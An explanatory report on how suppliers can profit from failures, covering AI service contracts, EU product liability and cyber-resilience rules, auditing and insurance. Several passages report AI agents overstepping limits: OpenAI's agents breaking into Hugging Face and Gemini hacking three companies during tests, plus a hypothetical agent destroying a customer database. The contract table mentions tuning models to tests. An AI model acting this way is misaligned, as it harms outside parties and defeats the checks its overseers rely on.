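| What the buyer pays for | How the supplier can exploit it | How the buyer can exploit it |
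|---|---|---|
| Aircraft ready to fly | Negotiate low targets, or blame others for idle time | Blame the supplier for delays its own crews caused |
| Parts in stock | Stock more spares and leave the part as it is | Budget for too few parts, then withhold the fee |
| Uptime, with service credits | Ignore faults that don't stop the service | Claim credits for outages in its own network |
| Finished tasks | Avoid hard tasks, or count abandoned ones as finished | Send hopeless tasks, or deny that good work succeeded |
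| Answers that pass a test | Tune the model to the test | Mark good answers as failures |
| Long answers, or short ones that pass an inspection | Pad a cheap model's answers | Misreport the inspection |
| A running record of passes and failures | Mix models in a way the contract didn't foresee | Report false scores |

An independent tester could prevent some of these abuses, but somebody would have to pay the tester and keep it independent. Automatic tests, such as checks on whether a program runs correctly, leave less room for argument. They work best if the customer keeps some of them secret, so that the supplier can't tune its model to them.

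None of these AI contracts handles rare, severe failures well. Suppose an agent destroys a customer's database once in 10,000 tasks and each incident costs the customer $1 million. The customer's average loss is $100 a task, but a provider paid $180 for each pass loses only that one payment, or about two cents a task. A customer with 1,000 tasks a month would wait ten months on average for the first incident, so the record of passes would give little warning. The contract would need a $1 million penalty to give the provider the same stake as the customer, and few providers would accept that without insurance or a much higher price.

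## Can liability, free patches and independent checks correct the incentive?

Few customers can persuade a supplier to accept a $1 million penalty for a rare disaster, and people who never bought the product have no contract to negotiate. A law can impose such penalties on every supplier. Supporters expect suppliers to take more care once failures cost them enough. Critics reply that suppliers will instead spend money hiding failures and pass the remaining costs on to buyers through higher prices.

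Both outcomes are possible in the model of the supplier's choice, where the supplier earns m and loses l on each failure. Suppose the supplier in the worked example still earns $3,000 per repair, but a new law makes it pay the buyer's $10,000 of downtime whenever the buyer can prove the design was at fault. If buyers can prove this 80 percent of the time, the 1,000 breakdowns that a redesign would prevent cost the supplier $8 million in damages and bring in $3 million in repair profit, a net loss of $5 million. Preventing them with the $2 million redesign would leave the supplier $3 million better off.

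But suppose the supplier could halve the share of cases that buyers can prove by spending $500,000 on fighting claims and keeping fewer records. It would then pay $4 million in damages, keep the repair profit and lose $1.5 million overall, which is less than the redesign would cost. The law therefore has to make concealment expensive too.

### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by a defective product even if nobody was careless. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product. The rules are due to apply to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026.

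A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A company that leaves a dangerous security flaw unpatched can therefore owe damages for the resulting harm. Its liability isn't reduced because a hacker also contributed to the harm, and it can't limit its liability to the victim by contract.

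The Directive also deals with concealment. Claimants must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but once they have shown that their claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. In the example, refusing to disclose the records would raise the buyers' chance of winning. But the rule covers only evidence that the manufacturer has, so a company that keeps few records has little to disclose, and it helps only people who already suspect that a product harmed them.

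Under another provision, a court can't treat a product as defective merely because a better version came out later. Without that rule, a supplier might hold back a fix for fear that it would look like an admission that the old version was defective.

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. An airline grounded by faulty software gets nothing. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and notes that the Directive does not cover lost money. If the Directive had applied to the Horizon accounting system, a subpostmaster could have claimed for a psychological illness and the losses that followed from it, but not for the money paid to make up a false shortfall.

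Each country also has to pass its own law, because a victim usually can't rely on a directive in a claim against a company. A late-summer review by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

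The national laws will differ on a defence that could matter a good deal for AI. The Directive excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but lets countries drop this defence in some cases. Finland doesn't allow it, whereas Germany keeps it for nearly all products. AI developers often discover how a model can fail only after millions of people have used it, so they are likely to rely on this defence.

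### Limits on damages between companies

Companies that buy software still depend on their contracts, which usually limit damages. A common clause caps them at the fees paid over the previous year and excludes lost profits. American courts generally enforce such clauses between businesses unless the supplier was grossly negligent, as Delta alleges CrowdStrike was.

Vendors have a fair argument for these caps. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers, and a serious outage would cost an airline $50 million and the other 999 customers $10,000 each. If the chance of an outage is 1 percent a year, the expected damages are about $600,000 a year, including $500,000 for the airline. If the vendor charged everyone the same price, it would have to add $600 a year to each bill to cover them, although the other customers each expect to lose only $100. The airline knows its own exposure and can prepare backup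 systems.

But the cap also leaves the vendor little reason to pay for precautions that mainly protect the airline. Some large buyers negotiate a higher limit for data breaches, and a vendor could sell higher limits to any buyer. A low price for a higher limit would signal quality, as a warranty does.

### Lawsuits against AI developers

Contracts don't protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into during a test. The new Directive wouldn't help Hugging Face either, because it is a company. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new law. One of them wants it to cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member,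 argued that the existing AI Act is enough, although parts of it are not yet in force. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also raises the question of who is responsible for harm before a system goes on sale.

American courts may be the first to test whether liability can correct the incentive. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. If the state wins, developers will have to expect to pay when their systems harm people who are not customers. Four days earlier, nonprofits including Public Citizen had sued OpenAI and four other developers to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. That suit wouldn't make developers pay for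 each failure.

The word "foreseeable" matters because such incidents are no longer rare. *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026) lists similar disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, and a report that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test in May. Uren considers them closer to failures that reasonable controls would have prevented than to surprises. A developer that knows of these cases will find it harder to argue in court that it couldn't have foreseen the next one.

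Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that developers should be "liable for what they build and generate". He said the leading AI companies were instead asking for protection from liability, or for exemptions from competition law so they could coordinate on safety. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's Sam Altman has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

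The risk of concealment is greatest here because the developer often holds the only complete records of a test. If every company that discloses an incident gets sued, others may hide theirs. Courts and legislators could reduce that risk by setting much higher penalties for failures that the developer hid, as a client can do with a security provider.

### Free security updates

Right-to-repair rules lower the margin on repairs by letting other firms do the work. The Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Union adopted in October 2024, requires manufacturers of connected devices and software to supply security updates free of charge, so the margin m on a patch falls to zero and l includes the cost of writing it. The exception is a product tailor-made for a business customer that agrees to other terms.

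Manufacturers must provide these updates for as long as they expect customers to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. They must also tell buyers the month and year when support ends. Security updates must be separate from new features where technically feasible, which makes it harder to sell a fix as part of a paid upgrade. Products must also have secure default settings and record relevant internal activity. Microsoft's critics complained about weak defaults and missing logs, but much cloud software falls outside the Act, which covers cloud services only where a product depends on its manufacturer's own remote processing.

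Most of these duties apply from December 11, 2027, and only to products sold or substantially modified after that date. *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (The Brussels Times, 2026) explains that the reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, and also cover older products. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to warn the authorities and 72 hours to send details. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The timetable for severe security incidents is similar, but the final report is due a month after the detailed notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

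An EU proposal summarised in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* would let companies report a cyber incident once instead of separately under several laws. A separate change that took effect in August 2026 aligns the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement with the Cyber Resilience Act, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Fines for breaking the Act's main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For Microsoft, the limit would be about $5.3 billion, based on its revenue in the year to June 2023. A company can also owe damages under the Product Liability Directive, which requires courts to presume a product defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred. The Act also requires manufacturers to document their products' flaws, which makes it riskier to keep few records. But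 most of the Act's requirements start a year after the liability rules, so the two laws will reinforce each other only weakly at first.

### Whether the cost returns in the price

Vendors will probably recover much of the cost of free updates through higher prices. Suppose a vendor has 100,000 customers, and 60,000 of them pay $12 a year for security updates over five years. The vendor collects $3.6 million and spends $2.5 million writing the patches. If updates become free, it can collect the same amount by adding $36 to the purchase price. Former subscribers each save $24. The other 40,000 customers each pay $36 more but now get patches, which also protect people whom attackers might have reached through those customers' computers.

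Making updates free changes the vendor's incentive even if its income stays the same. Suppose the vendor could spend $600,000 rewriting a weak part of the program and save $1 million in patching costs. If it sells updates by subscription, 20,000 customers might notice that the product now has few flaws and stop paying. The vendor would then lose $1.2 million in subscriptions and end up $800,000 worse off. If updates are free, it has no subscriptions to lose and gains $400,000.

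Vendors can still charge for monitoring and other add-ons, so some may use these to replace the revenue they made from failures. The support date may do more to help buyers, who can compare how long two products will receive updates before paying for either. Nobody has yet measured the effect on prices, because the duty to supply free updates hasn't started.

### Small suppliers and slower releases

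The same duty costs a small supplier far more per customer. In the example, five years of patches cost the large vendor $25 per customer. A developer with 500 customers who spends $20,000 a year on upkeep would pay $200 per customer over the same period. Tsai (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, quotes a software maker who calls the future requirements "extremely heavy". The software maker objects that each purchase of a particular version restarts the five years, and that customers must be able to keep their old operating systems.

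Both laws make some allowance for this. A vendor may patch only its newest version if users of older versions can upgrade for free without buying new equipment. Small firms aren't fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, and the Commission can provide a simpler form for their paperwork. The liability rules let a larger manufacturer agree to waive its right to reclaim damages from a small software maker whose code it uses. Both laws also largely exempt volunteers who publish free software outside any business.

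Januschewsky, who builds his own app with an AI coding tool, thinks the liability rules matter more to small software businesses than the AI Act does. With AI, one person can write a program much more easily than they can support it for five years, so some small developers may decide not to sell in Europe. Buyers would then have less choice, but they would also avoid products that nobody could have maintained.

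The Act could also slow releases, because it bars manufacturers from selling a product with a known flaw that attackers could exploit. In Arora and colleagues' model, customers are sometimes better off with an early release and a later patch. AI scanners make the rule harder to apply, because a scan in the week before release may produce hundreds of unchecked warnings. A vendor might then delay the product, or avoid scanning so that it doesn't learn of any flaws. The Act requires regular security testing, so a vendor can't avoid testing altogether, but a careless one can still test superficially.

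### Separating the seller from the checker

The vendor's review business earns failure revenue by checking the vendor's own work. One remedy is to forbid the vendor from selling both the work and the review. The United States applied a version of this rule to auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and about $27 million from other work for it, so an honest but unwelcome audit put both incomes at risk. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred the auditors of listed companies from selling their audit clients most kinds of consulting, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. Auditors can still give tax advice if a committee of the client's board approves it.

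Under a similar rule for AI coding tools, another company would do the reviewing, so the vendor in the earlier example would no longer lose $20,000 a month in review sales by improving its coding model. But the customer would lose the convenience of buying the coding tool and the reviews from one supplier, and the reviewer would still have a reason to exaggerate defects. A milder rule could require vendors to make their coding tools work equally well with other companies' reviewers.

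*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes outside audits of the leading AI developers. Auditors would get secure access to confidential information, check the companies' safety and security claims, and examine how the companies make decisions and how their models behave. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Several contributors work for organisations that already assess AI systems and could gain work from such a scheme.

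The proposal defines four levels of assurance. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lowest level, and can rule out serious deception only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues consider the lowest level the peak of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two are not yet feasible, so for now an audit is more likely to catch an honest mistake than deliberate deception.

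### Who pays the auditor

The post-Enron ban removed the consulting income but left companies to choose and pay their own auditors. Suppose an auditor expects $1 million in future profit from a client and thinks a bad report would raise the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points. Giving an honest bad report would then cost the auditor $300,000 in expected profit.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a more independent system of pollution audits in a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there usually picked and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some readings checked again. These auditors reported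 more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of who paid. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also simpler than judging an AI company's safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues want something similar explored urgently. They also recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and that people wait for a period before moving between AI companies and audit firms. They propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created for accounting.

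### Insurance

Insurance can strengthen or weaken liability. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insured companies cause less harm than uninsured ones. Insurance by itself creates moral hazard. Insurers can offset this by charging safer clients less, making clients pay part of each loss, inspecting them and refusing cover to those with poor safeguards. But insurers have also charged too little to win customers, accepted box-ticking in place of real precautions, and encouraged clients to hide information.

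Insurance helps most when a company could cause more harm than it could pay for. Suppose a company with $500 million in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident. A $2 million safeguard would halve that chance, preventing $5 million of expected harm a year. The company would not buy it, because the company can lose at most its own assets, so the safeguard would save it only $250,000. If the law made the company insure the full $10 billion, and the insurer cut its premium from $10 million to $5 million for companies with the safeguard, the company would save $3 million after paying for the safeguard. But if the insurer charged everyone $10 million, the company would have even less reason to buy the safeguard than it had without insurance, since the insurer would bear the whole loss.

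Companies that can't pay are already a problem in AI. Futurism reported that Character.AI, a companion chatbot service sued over the deaths of underage users, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026.

Trout expects insurance to help less with routine product failures, because customers and ordinary liability already give suppliers some reason to prevent them. He thinks it could help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, and he recommends requiring the few largest AI developers to insure against these, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, which would give it a reason to monitor the other developers. He would not let a developer use an insurer that it alone owns, since it would then be insuring itself. Insurers have little history of AI catastrophes from which to set premiums, so early prices would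 be partly guesswork. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which didn't fund the research.

### What early data would show

The reporting duty offers the first chance to measure how often manufacturers conceal flaws. Security researchers and government agencies publish lists of flaws that attackers are using. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which receives the manufacturers' reports, could publish the share of listed flaws that the manufacturer had reported before an outsider did. If outsiders found 200 such flaws in a year and manufacturers had already reported 180 of them, the rule would be working well. If manufacturers had reported only 60, someone would need to find out whether they had hidden the rest or failed to notice them, which inspectors could do by checking the companies' internal records. The Commission must report on the reporting platform by September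 2028.

Researchers could make a rough comparison between compensation claims in Hungary and Croatia and those in countries that miss the deadline for adopting the liability rules. This would show whether the rules help victims but not whether they lead to better products, because software companies sell much the same program everywhere. The Commission will also publish a database of appeal court judgments. It will be of little use for several years, because most cases settle or end before an appeal, and it won't include cases that victims never knew they could bring.

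An analyst could test whether free updates improve software design by comparing flaws and prices in products sold to European consumers before and after December 2027, when free updates become compulsory. The comparison group would be tailor-made business software whose customers have agreed to keep paying for updates. Fewer new flaws per consumer product would suggest that removing the charge changed how vendors build software. Higher prices with no fall in flaws would mean that buyers were still paying for the same patches through the purchase price.
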